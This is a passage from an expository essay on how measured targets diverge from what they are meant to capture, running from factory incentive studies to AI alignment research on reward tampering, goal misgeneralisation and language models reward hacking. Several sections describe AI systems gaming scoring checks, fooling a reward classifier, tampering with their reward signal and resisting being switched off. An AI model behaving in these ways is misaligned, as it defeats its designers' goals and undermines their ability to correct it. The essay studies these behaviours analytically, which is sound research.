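It is harder to say whether the game has a reliable link to the world, because the only tokens involved are the ones in the engine. The score tracks their positions perfectly, but they can't crack, and no customer will ever try to use one. A factory owner could accept a robot for which −4 is only a number, but would still need the score to be reliable evidence that the tokens are usable. The game can't show whether it would be, because every token in it is usable.

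## What measured targets have done in factories

For generations, factories have rewarded people for hitting measured targets, and economists have studied the results. These results can help show how far a score can diverge from the output of usable goods, which the sorting game can't. In 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr gave the problem its best-known name in his article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. A small example is a plant that pays workers for each token they sort and hopes they don't crack any.

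Kerr's word "folly" suggests that managers ought to know better. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that an inconsistent-looking reward can be sensible, because modern organisations, including some that Kerr had criticised, often need to serve two contradictory goals at once. A manager who pays for speed may know that care matters and rely on inspectors, or on the workers' own habits, to protect it. Whether that is folly depends on how much less careful the work becomes when the plant starts paying for speed.

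### The nail factory

In a well-known story from the Soviet Union, planners gave a nail factory a target for the number of nails, and it produced vast quantities of tiny ones. When they changed the target to weight, it produced a few enormous ones.

There is little evidence that the nail factory story is true. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a single gigantic nail hanging from a crane. A worker asks who needs it, and an official answers that it does not matter because they have fulfilled the plan. In 1957 *Newsweek* told the story as fact, with both kinds of nail, and placed the factory in Kuibyshev on the Volga. But a short item in an American magazine during the Cold War is weak evidence, and the cartoon may have come first. It seems best to treat the nail factory as a joke about a real problem. The economist Alec Nove wrote that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously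 heavy and thick for this sort of reason. One maker of chemical equipment avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and planners measured its output by weight.

In these cases the number was accurate, since the steel did weigh that much. Soviet managers could also meet a target by reporting goods that did not exist. They called these *pripiski*, or "add-ons", and the archives contain much better evidence for them than for the nails. Harrison (2009) recounts in *Forging Success* that the government issued a secret decree against the practice in July 1946. In the four months from that October, the courts tried 249 people for it, convicted 242 and sentenced four of them to death.

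A false report usually required a conspiracy, because someone who knew the truth had to sign it. Local party officials were supposed to oversee the managers, but many were willing to help them because their own careers depended on the plan's success. Even so, Harrison concludes that false accounting was pervasive but mostly small in scale. In surveys during the 1980s, former officials likewise said that a little padding was normal but a large lie was dangerous because other people were checking. One common trick was to "borrow" output from the next accounting period.

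Nove proposed a "law of equal cheating", which held that managers' padding of their reports would distort the level of Soviet output but not its growth. Suppose that real output rises from 100 to 103 and managers add 5% in both years. They report 105 and then 108.15, so reported growth is still the correct 3%. The sociologist and Soviet specialist Stephen Shenfield objected that padding might increase when the plan became more ambitious. If managers add 8% in the second year, they report 111.24, and growth appears to be almost 6%. A score with a constant bias is still useful for comparisons, but on Shenfield's account the pressure to hit the target can change the bias.

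In an earlier chapter, *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, Harrison (2002) calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law. Official figures put 1987 output at 10.8 times the 1950 level, while the CIA estimated 5.8 times. Padded reports can't explain the whole gap, partly because the two series measured somewhat different things. The Soviet economist Grigorii Khanin, an early critic of the official statistics, estimated an average growth rate very close to the CIA's.

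The steel mill and the manager's false report correspond to different failures in a robot. A robot that sorts quickly but cracks tokens is like the steel mill, because its score accurately measures the wrong thing. A robot that shines a red light into the camera is like the manager with the false report, because its score is wrong even about what it is supposed to measure. Better sensors could help with the second robot, but the first would need a different score.

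### Paying for speed and losing care

Paying workers for output can be unwise even when output is easy to measure and workers respond strongly to incentives. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out a model that can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage instead. The explanation is that a job usually has several parts, and paying for one part draws effort away from the others.

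A simplified version shows how this works. Let *s* be the change in a worker's effort on speed and *g* the change in effort on care, both compared with what the worker does for a fixed wage. The worker isn't idle on a fixed wage. Economists assume that people put in some effort anyway, perhaps out of concern for the employer or because doing nothing is boring. Departing from this comfortable level is a strain, and extra speed makes care harder to keep up:

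strain = ½*s*² + ½*g*² + ½*sg*

If the owner pays *p* points for each unit of speed and nothing for care, the worker does best with *s* = 4*p*/3 and *g* = −2*p*/3. Nobody decided to be careless. Easing off on care simply makes the extra speed less tiring. Now suppose that a unit of speed is worth 9 points to the owner and a unit of care is worth 12:

| Pay per unit of speed | Change in speed | Change in care | Gain to the owner before wages | Strain on the worker | Gain minus strain |
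|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +4 | −2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | +8 | −4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 9 | +12 | −6 | 36 | 54 | −18 |

The last column leaves out the piece-rate payments because whatever the owner pays, the worker receives. It therefore shows what the two of them have to share. Paying the full 9 points that speed is worth leaves them 18 points worse off than a fixed wage would. The best rate is

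value of speed − ½ × value of care = 9 − 6 = 3

The ½ comes from the last term of the strain formula and reflects how strongly working faster reduces care. The owner should pay the full 9 if care is worthless. If care were worth 18, the best rate would be zero, so the owner should pay a fixed wage even if every unit could be counted perfectly.

### An experiment in five factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested this prediction on 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China. The workers packed clocks, alarm devices and attachments for GPS units, or did simple assembly work on clock modules. Managers recorded each worker's output but checked the quality of at most 5% of the products. They did not record who had made the products they checked, so careless work was practically untraceable.

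The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check everything and match each defect to a worker. The workers didn't know they were part of an experiment. After a baseline period, usually a day, half of them received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups swapped in the next round. The target averaged 24% above normal output, and the bonus averaged about 40% of base pay.

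Output in the bonus round was 25.6% above the baseline. The encouraging letter alone raised it by 9.4%, so the money accounted for the remaining 16.2 percentage points.

Quality got worse, though it is harder to say by how much. In the main estimate, which compares each worker's results across rounds, the defect rate was 72.4% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone. The plain averages were 0.9% in the baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. By that measure, the bonus rate was only about a third higher than the letter rate, and the difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The main estimate uses logarithms, and about a quarter of the observations had no defects, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate before taking its logarithm. Hong and colleagues report that the size of this number doesn't affect their results and that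 the effect has the same direction without logarithms. The evidence that defects increased is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an increase of 72%.

By comparison, the letter raised output without a detectable increase in defects in the main estimates. This suggests that these workers could speed up without becoming careless, and that paying for speed made the difference. The plain averages are again less clear, because the defect rate rose between the baseline and the letter round.

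### How far the experiment confirms the model

The results depended heavily on how the factories normally paid workers. At the three firms that paid a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percentage points more than the letter did, and the defect rate by 97.0%. At the other two, which already paid a piece rate, the extra output was only 3.7 points, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), the published version of the study, also reports a significant loss of quality only for workers on a fixed wage.

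So the experiment confirms the basic prediction where a plant starts paying for something it had not paid for before. The result for piece-rate workers is harder to interpret. It doesn't establish that piece rates are harmless, because the model implies that these workers had already sacrificed some care for speed before the researchers arrived. The experiment can't show whether this had happened, because the piece-rate factories did different jobs, and a defect in a clock module isn't comparable with one in a boxed alarm.

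Predicting the weak response to the bonus requires an additional assumption. In the simplified model above, each extra unit of speed is harder than the last by the same amount, so raising the rate from 3 to 6 has the same effect on effort as introducing a rate of 3. Hong and colleagues predict a smaller response from people already on a piece rate by assuming, among other things, that these increases in difficulty grow as the worker speeds up. This is plausible for someone already working fast, but the contrast between the two groups tests that assumption as well as the original theory. Nobody assigned factories to a pay system at random, so some other difference between the three firms and the other two could also explain the contrast.

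The bonus lasted about a day, and the workers probably expected it to be a one-off. That may have encouraged them to work at a pace that nobody could keep up for a month. But people who work under a bonus scheme for years have time to find ways around it that would not occur to them in a day.

### What the defects cost

Hong and colleagues note briefly that output still went up after subtracting the defects. The plain averages give an idea of the scale. Suppose that a worker makes 100 units an hour with only the letter, that the bonus raises this by 16.2%, and that each unit can have just one defect. (In the experiment, some products could have several.)

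| | Letter only | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Units made | 100 | 116.2 |
| Defective | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Good | 98.8 | 114.3 |

The factory gets about 15.5 more good units and 0.66 more bad ones. Leaving wages and materials aside, the factory gains unless one bad unit does as much harm as about 24 good units are worth. A clock in a creased box does far less harm than that, but an alarm that fails to sound during a burglary could easily do more. These workers did far less damage than the invented robot in the fast run.

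The bonus added 40% to wages for 16% more output, which raised the labour cost of each unit by about a fifth. The letter cost almost nothing, and the gain in output that came with it was more than half the further gain from the bonus. The experiment was meant to test how people respond to a bonus, not to find the most profitable one, so this isn't a criticism of it. But an owner who looked only at hourly output would have rated the bonus round the best of the three.

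### When quality held up

Most earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality from paying for quantity. In the economist Edward Lazear's study of a firm that fitted car windscreens, workers earned a piece rate but had to replace faulty windscreens at their own cost. Another group of researchers found that people on a piece rate did better work than people on a fixed wage. Two of the Fujian researchers had already run a similar bonus experiment at one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could see the quality of the work, and found no sign that workers sacrificed it.

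These results deserve more attention than they usually get. Collections of stories about perverse targets leave out the targets that worked, so they can show how a score goes wrong but give almost no evidence of how often. Studies that follow a whole group of workers are a better guide, and on the whole they suggest the typical loss is modest.

Hong and colleagues think many of the earlier studies found so little because the employer could see the unrewarded part of the work. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have reason to do that part well, even without extra pay for it. They cite a study of an economics journal that paid its referees to submit reports on time. The reports came in faster, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' identities, did not get worse. But the anonymous comments to the authors became slightly shorter.

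They advise an employer who can't pay for every part of a job to at least observe the unpaid parts and perhaps publish the results. That works because people connect being watched with what may happen to them later. Nothing in the blogger's planner makes that connection, so inspecting every token it sorts wouldn't change its choices unless the inspection changed its reward.

### From wages to reward functions

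Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the economics of contracts to reward functions. An ideal contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, drafting takes effort, and some things can't be verified in court. They argue that designers of reward functions face similar limits, so they should treat mistaken rewards as normal and plan for them.

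They use the multitask model to explain one common mistake. A designer may think of fetching coffee as a single task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. Some parts of driving are also easier to score than others. Arriving quickly without speeding or crashing is fairly easy to reward, but making room for other drivers is not. They suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than seems natural, so that an unreliable reward for cooperative driving can still have an effect. In some cases, it may be better not to reward an easily measured result.

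This lesson needs adjusting before it applies to a planner. In the table above, a piece rate of 3 works better than 9 because the worker keeps more of the care they take without being paid for it. A planner has no such care. If speed is the only thing in its reward function, it chooses the same run whether a unit of speed earns 9 points, 3 points or a hundredth of a point, because multiplying every total by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If speed earns nothing, which is the equivalent of a fixed wage, all runs tie. The planner then has no reason to move the robot, which can stand still as the blogger's robot did before anyone controlled it.

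Weakening a machine's reward for speed can help only if something else counteracts that reward. In the car example, this is the unreliable reward for cooperative driving. On a sorting line, it could be a rough estimate of how hard the gripper squeezes. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from a base policy has a similar effect, since it discourages the machine from abandoning a careful way of working, much like a worker's habits.

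Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that unpaid care comes largely from outside the contract. In their example, a robot learns to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. If its reward covers only boxes, the robot will ignore the vase. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes will walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it might lead to a bill, dismissal, a bad reputation or shame. Courts and customs supply the terms that the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need some way to draw on these outside norms, because nobody could write them all into a reward function.

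The Fujian results give a rough measure of how much employers get from this source. The workers had a generous bonus for speed and almost no chance of being caught, yet they still avoided more than 98% of the mistakes they could have made. This was partly because the tasks were easy. But a plant that copied the bonus formula into a robot's reward function could not count on the same defect rate, because the formula didn't reward the care that the workers took anyway.

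One suggestion in the paper is to reward a machine for more of what its owner ultimately gains from the work. The equivalent in economics is selling the firm to the worker, who then has every reason to look after it. A system that labels photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly for advertising income and for avoiding bad publicity. A sorting robot could lose points when a customer returns a batch. This would penalize cracked tokens even if nobody had thought of cracks, but the returns might arrive weeks later and wouldn't show which squeeze of the gripper caused the damage.

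### Keeping the machines busy

Factories also use software to decide which jobs go to which machines and when. A designer could reward the software for keeping machines busy, since an idle machine costs money, or for keeping waiting times short, since customers want their orders quickly. Both goals are easy to measure, but they conflict with each other.

For a single machine, a standard formula from queueing theory shows the conflict. If jobs arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly in a certain typical way (an exponential distribution), and *u* is the share of time the machine is busy, then

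average wait before processing = average processing time × *u*/(1 − *u*)

With jobs that take 10 minutes on average, the waits are:

| Machine busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 190 minutes |

Software that controlled how much work to accept and earned reward only for busy machines would keep accepting jobs while the queue grew without limit. If it earned reward only for short waits, it would accept hardly any jobs. A designer could combine the two, giving *v* points for full use of the machine and taking away *w* points for each average processing time that a job has to wait. The best share of busy time is then

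*u* = 1 − √(*w*/*v*)

If *v* is 100 times *w*, the software should keep the machine busy 90% of the time. If *v* is 400 times *w*, it should aim for 95%, which more than doubles the wait. A designer who looked only at the utilisation figures might think this increase of 5 percentage points was minor.

This arithmetic describes an idealised machine, and a real plant has breakdowns, rush orders and jobs that have to run in batches. But waiting generally rises steeply near full use in queues with random variation. So a score can be accurate and good for the plant over most of its range, and still do harm if the software raises it to its maximum.

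### Robots that passed the test

A robot's success is often harder to measure than a machine's running time, because someone has to turn a camera image into a number. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes robots at the University of California, Berkeley, that learned from rewards in the real world. The work is old for robotics and is not evidence of how often current robots fail, but it clearly shows two kinds of failure.

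In one test, a robot had to drape a cloth over a box. For comparison, the researchers tried a simple hand-written reward based on the distance between the gripper and its goal, which is almost exactly the blogger's cost function. The gripper moved to the goal in a straight line, the quickest way to reduce the distance, but no straight-line movement can drape the cloth. The cost fell as intended even though the cloth wasn't draped over the box. As with the heavy steel, the measured distance was correct but wasn't what mattered.

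In another test, a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier, a program trained on images to estimate the probability that the task was complete. The robot learned an odd arm movement that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The training images had included nothing like that movement, so the classifier had never learned to reject it. The probability was false, like the figures in a padded Soviet report. The Soviet managers knew they were lying, however, whereas the robot's training procedure had only kept movements that earned a high reward.

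Learned rewards worked well after the researchers changed how the classifier learned and let the robot ask a person to judge some of its attempts. A robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster in slightly over an hour, asking a person 25 questions. Learning to drape the cloth and learning to put a book into an empty slot on a shelf each took less than four hours and fewer than 75 questions. In the cloth task, the learned reward succeeded where the hand-written one had failed. All three successes depended on a person who could tell from a picture whether the job was done, which is easy with a mug on a coaster but would be much harder with a token that has a crack on its underside.

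A test can also measure one step of a task correctly but miss problems that appear later. Valerio Ortenzi and colleagues made this argument about robot grasping in a 2019 paper, which Lockwood (2019) summarises in *Why robots need to understand motive like humans do*. Researchers had usually counted a grasp as successful if the robot held the object securely. In one hypothetical example from the paper, a factory robot picks up a package without damaging it but covers the barcode with its gripper. The grasp succeeds by the usual measure, but the company can no longer track the package, and the delivery system breaks down. Similarly, the handle is conventionally considered the best place for a robot to hold a screwdriver, but if the robot then passes the screwdriver to someone, the blade points at them.

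These are thought experiments. They are persuasive because the grasping score has no obvious flaw. Almost any job that involves picking things up requires a secure grip, and a robot that dropped packages would be useless however clearly it displayed their barcodes. The score fails only when the grip prevents the next step. An engineer who tests the gripper alone might never find the problem, though it would probably show up on the first morning that someone tried to scan the packages.

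## Whether a trained system pursues its reward

The Berkeley robot that fooled its classifier with an odd arm movement earned the highest reward available, but its training gives little reason to say that it was pursuing the reward. The training procedure would have strengthened that movement whether or not anything inside the robot represented the score.

The blogger does not distinguish a planner, which maximises its reward by construction, from a trained policy, which needs the reward function only during training. Suppose somebody changes the −4 for a wrong bin to +4 overnight. In the morning the planner starts filling the wrong bins, because that now earns more reward than sorting correctly. A robot with a trained policy sorts as well as it did the day before, because it no longer uses the reward function, and only more training would change its behaviour.

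### What a reward does in training

REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, shows where the number goes. Let *p* be the chance that the policy puts a red token on the top line, which is the right one. The policy stores a single preference θ, and *p* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>), so a higher θ makes the top line more likely. After each placement the training procedure changes θ by

learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*) if the token went to the top line

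−learning rate × reward × *p* if it went to the bottom line

When θ is 0, *p* is 50%. With a learning rate of 0.1, a right placement, which earns 1 point, raises θ by 0.05 and *p* to about 51%. A wrong placement, which loses 4 points, raises θ by 0.2 and *p* to about 55%. The procedure uses the reward only to set the size and direction of each change. Four right placements in a row would raise θ from 0 to about 0.19, almost the same as one wrong placement. Someone who inspected the policy afterwards could not tell which had happened, or that the designer had chosen the number 4.

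A large neural network can hold many preferences, and it could learn to represent its reward and pursue it. Training a network with rewards isn't enough to show that it does this, because the outcome depends on the particular training.

Even for a planner, "maximising the reward" can mean two things. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe current-RF optimisation, in which the system judges future events by the reward function it has now. Suppose one plan sorts ten tokens for 10 points, and another rewrites the reward function so that standing still earns 1,000 points a minute. The rewrite is worth nothing under the current function, so this planner sorts the tokens. A planner that predicts what number it will receive, under whatever function is then in force, would choose the rewrite. Current-RF optimisation removes the reason to tamper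 with the function, but the planner could still gain by shining a red light into the camera, because the current function would award points for the false image.

### Reward as reinforcement

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case that trained systems will not, in general, pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He thinks reward strengthens the computations a system was running when it acted well, and that these are usually about the task.

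Turner's everyday example is eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see these people. Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person becomes more likely to go out for pizza but not necessarily more interested in reward itself. Someone who had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might well become more interested in reward, and Turner accepts that a reward optimizer could arise this way.

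Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot that puts away trash while a person presses a button to reward it. On the sorting line, the supervisor would press the button whenever a token reached the right place. The robot eventually works out what the button does and could press it itself, but he asks why it would. Training has strengthened its ways of finding and moving tokens, and these now produce its decisions. A robot that cared about sorted tokens would also have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and neglect the tokens.

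Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce a system that seeks high reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution, likewise, selected for leaving descendants and produced people who care about food and love. This shows that a system need not pursue what it was selected for, but one counterexample can't show how often that happens. Turner concedes as much when he says that reward can be a system's target but needn't be.

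The button argument is weaker than the selection argument because it starts from a robot that already cares about tokens. The button was also pressed every time the robot did well, so training could have strengthened an interest in the button. Turner responds in part with a practical recommendation to keep the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do. This effectively concedes that an early accident could produce the wrong interest.

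Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that they don't apply to realistic training because they require the system to explore everything. A person who had to try every action would have to try every drug, and a robot that did so would soon wreck itself. He exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, from his argument. In a note added in 2023, he also limits the essay to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without planning.

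Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will come to seek reward directly, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training alone to produce this. He had reasoned that a system early in training wouldn't have learned about reward, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

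### The signal and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about a different kind of system. Their idealised agent plans far ahead, learns how the world works as it acts, and has to infer its goal from the rewards it receives. People send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this, because every good outcome it has seen came with a reward.

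Such an agent has a reason to find out which hypothesis is right. Suppose that a robot earns 10 points a minute by sorting, in a shift of 480 minutes. It could spend one minute, earning nothing, to test whether a red light shone into the camera also earns points. If it does, the robot can collect 60 points a minute from then on. Let *q* be the probability it gives to this. Then

expected points without the test = 480 × 10 = 4,800

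expected points with the test = 479 × 10 + *q* × 479 × 50 = 4,790 + 23,950*q*

The experiment is worth running if *q* is above 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,400, so a robot could be almost certain that its reward depends on the tokens and still have reason to run it. If the experiment succeeds, the robot also has a reason to stop anyone from moving the camera.

In an essay written after the paper, Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, restates the six assumptions behind the conclusion and discusses when each might fail. (The estimate in the title also depends on guesses about laws and politics.)

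1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. It might not need to if its task were narrow enough, because an agent can win at chess without ever asking where its reward comes from.
2. It understands what it could gain by learning more, and acts accordingly. An agent built to be pessimistic, or held close to imitating people, might not.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is about the signal. An agent that has seen nothing but chessboards probably would have one, since a world made of chessboards is simpler than a world that contains a computer running chess.
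4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap. In the example above, a robot that cared only about the next two minutes would need *q* to be above 0.2 before it ran the test.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it. Strict physical confinement might supply such a reason.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less able one in a contest that it is possible to win. Here the contest is with the people who control the reward.

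A robot that moves tokens along one line could easily violate several of these assumptions. It has few actions available and may never model how the camera's output becomes a number. Cohen makes no claim about such systems, and says he doesn't expect even human-level AI to pose the danger except by helping to build something more advanced.

The paper assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward, an assumption Turner disputes. Cohen responds with the example of a system that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must observe what raises the score, form theories about why, and act on them. He argues that this is deliberate reward-seeking, and that a system that found this strategy so useful in new games would try it elsewhere.

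Cohen's answer is convincing up to the last step. People play unfamiliar games in this way, but hardly any of them go on to tamper with the console. Critics of the essay gave the example of a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he wants. Cohen replies that humans aren't good models of a pure reinforcement learner because they are born with desires that reinforcement never taught them. He may be right, but then a system's resemblance to his agent depends on what besides reinforcement has shaped it, and for a language model that includes an enormous amount of human writing.

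His argument also depends on the agent continuing to receive reward. A robot whose training ended before it reached the plant receives no reward there, so it has no signal to control. Cohen accepts that an agent that has stopped learning can't carry out the experiment, but he expects developers to want systems that keep learning after deployment.

### Two places where the goal can change

Silver and Sutton proposed agents that keep learning from "grounded" rewards, which are based on measured results. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that such agents can go wrong in two separate ways. First, the designer may write a reward function that rewards the wrong behaviour, as with the robot that cracks tokens. Byrnes adds the example of a fitness assistant that gets more reward by strapping the user's step counter to a paint shaker.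 Second, the system may learn to pursue something else even if the reward function is fine.

The second failure arises because an agent of this kind usually judges its plans with a learned value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. Training pulls the estimate towards the true reward only in situations that come up, so it may be wrong about a plan that nobody has tried. The agent will correct a wrong estimate after trying the plan, but Byrnes points out that this doesn't help if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or to edit the reward function.

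His clearest example is someone who refuses an addictive drug they have never taken, to avoid becoming addicted. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, but the person's learned values lead them to refuse it. Some people with an addiction go further and take a medicine that blocks the pleasure or makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, which comes close to editing their own reward function.

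Turner uses much the same fact about people to argue that fears of reward-seeking machines are overblown. Byrnes sees it as bad news for the designer, who can't set a system's goals by choosing rewards if the system can override them for something it has learned to value. Turner and Byrnes agree about the mechanism, and Turner would accept that the learned values could be bad. They differ on how likely that is and what to do about it.

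Designers manage both failures by watching what the system does, switching it off, changing something and training it again. Byrnes calls this the usual debugging loop and thinks it will keep working for some time. It would stop working with a system that could foresee being switched off and plan to avoid it. He expects the agents that Silver and Sutton describe to become callously indifferent to people unless their rewards include something like human social instincts, which nobody yet knows how to write down. That prediction is about machines that don't exist yet, and he explicitly does not apply it to today's language models, whose behaviour he thinks comes mostly from imitating human text. His distinction between the two failures has much stronger support, because researchers have deliberately produced the second.

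### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that happened to coincide with the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any, so the reward function contains no mistake.

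In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the trained system still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

The coin still had some influence on the system's behavior. The researchers worked out how often a player would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their system missed it somewhat less often. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the problem shrank greatly. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to produce a system that found coins anywhere.

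Those repairs are easy for a designer who already knows that position is the problem. On a sorting line, if red tokens always came from the left feed during training, the robot might learn to send whatever comes from the left to the top line. Mixing the feeds would prevent this, but the designer would have to think of it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a system went for the coin when it kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any information about reward in those levels. If the method works more widely, a designer could show a robot new conditions without having to score them.

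Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation has two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the system to learn skills that carry over to new situations, since otherwise it fails there. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later. They expect systems to learn such a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

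Reading the coin experiment as evidence that a system doesn't pursue reward takes some care. A player who wanted only reward, and believed it was always at the right-hand end, would also run past the coin. The trained network had no memory from one moment to the next, so it couldn't have detected during the test that its usual destination no longer brought reward.

The system had two trained parts, as in Byrnes's account: a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. In a further test, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

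| Part of the system | What it favoured |
|---|---|
| Reward function | Touching the coin |
| Critic | Being next to the end wall |
| Policy | Moving right |

If the policy had been heading for the place where the system predicted reward, it should have stopped at the wall. Its behavior is therefore poor evidence that it pursued reward, and better evidence that it had a habit of going right, which used to earn reward. The result also makes it doubtful that a trained system must have one goal for an observer to discover, since here the policy's behavior did not match the system's reward prediction.

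### Yellow gems and spare keys

In another experiment, the system learned to navigate mazes to a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving aside cases where the route to the gem ran through the line. They call this goal misgeneralisation if the designer wanted lines, but it is a success if the designer wanted yellow things. Every reward in training was equally consistent with both goals, so the system could not have learned from the reward which one the designer meant. This supports Turner's claim that a reward does not specify a goal.

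The keys-and-chests test comes closer to what people ordinarily mean by a goal. The system earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The system still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of the keys and the detour delayed its reward. Occasionally it even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

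The system found its way to keys through mazes it had never seen, which suggests that it had another goal. However, a strong habit of moving towards anything key-shaped would produce the same paths, and it explains somewhat better why the system chased the pictures of keys on the display.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way of making the difference between goal-directed and other behaviour exact. They compare how probable the system's path would be if it were pursuing some reward or other with how probable it would be under an arbitrary program with no goal:

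goal-directed if *P*(path | pursuing some reward) > *P*(path | arbitrary program)

The researchers tried this in a small grid world, on a path that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path was goal-directed. For a path that got stuck when the starting point moved, it gave 0.07. So the method can distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, at least in a small world, but the researchers say the computation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger ones. The method also can't identify a system that pursues its reward signal, because the only goals it considers in the grid world are places on the grid.

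### Language models that cheat on tests

Unlike those game-playing systems, language models can have some idea of what a reward is, and their training text includes discussions of reward hacking. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers were getting impossibly high scores on its tests of programming and AI research. They did so by exploiting faults in the scoring or interfering with the set-up of the task instead of solving the problem. METR had tried the tasks out on people and AI systems to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult.

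METR argues that the models understood what the users wanted, because they showed awareness that the behaviour went against the users' intentions and disowned such strategies when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, includes a comparison that supports this. A model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, and in 95% when the instructions asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase could be due to chance if the number of attempts was small, but the added instruction did not produce the large fall one would expect if the model had been confused about what was allowed.

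Researchers use "reward hacking" for two different things. In the sense used so far, it means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal, whatever the system is trying to achieve. It can also mean trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, which Turner said training would not usually produce. METR found a great deal of the first kind, which does not refute Turner's claim about the second. The models were also being tested, not trained, so a high score on METR's tasks brought them no reward in the technical sense.

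The models' behaviour must therefore have come from earlier training, and it fits several explanations. In training, programs that passed the automatic checks probably earned reward however they did it, so the models may have kept a habit of getting checks to pass. They may instead have acquired passing the check as a goal, and so look for new ways to pass when the old ones don't work. Or they may be seeking reward and treating the test as if it were training. The variety of loopholes they found counts somewhat against a simple habit. Their answers when asked about cheating don't help to choose between the explanations, because a model could disown cheating under any of them.

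A model's written reasoning also doesn't settle whether it pursues reward. Turner notes that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it might just mean doing well. It might also be repeating what it has read about how AI systems think, or it might want the reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

In one case, a habit is by far the best explanation. MIRI summarises an account that OpenAI published in April 2026 of why its models kept bringing up goblins. A reward model had scored answers that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar answers that did not. The models trained on it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, which strengthened the tendency. This can be explained without supposing that the models wanted reward or cared about goblins. Any model that picked up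 the habit from earlier models' answers was copying text, and would have done so even if it had received no reward itself.

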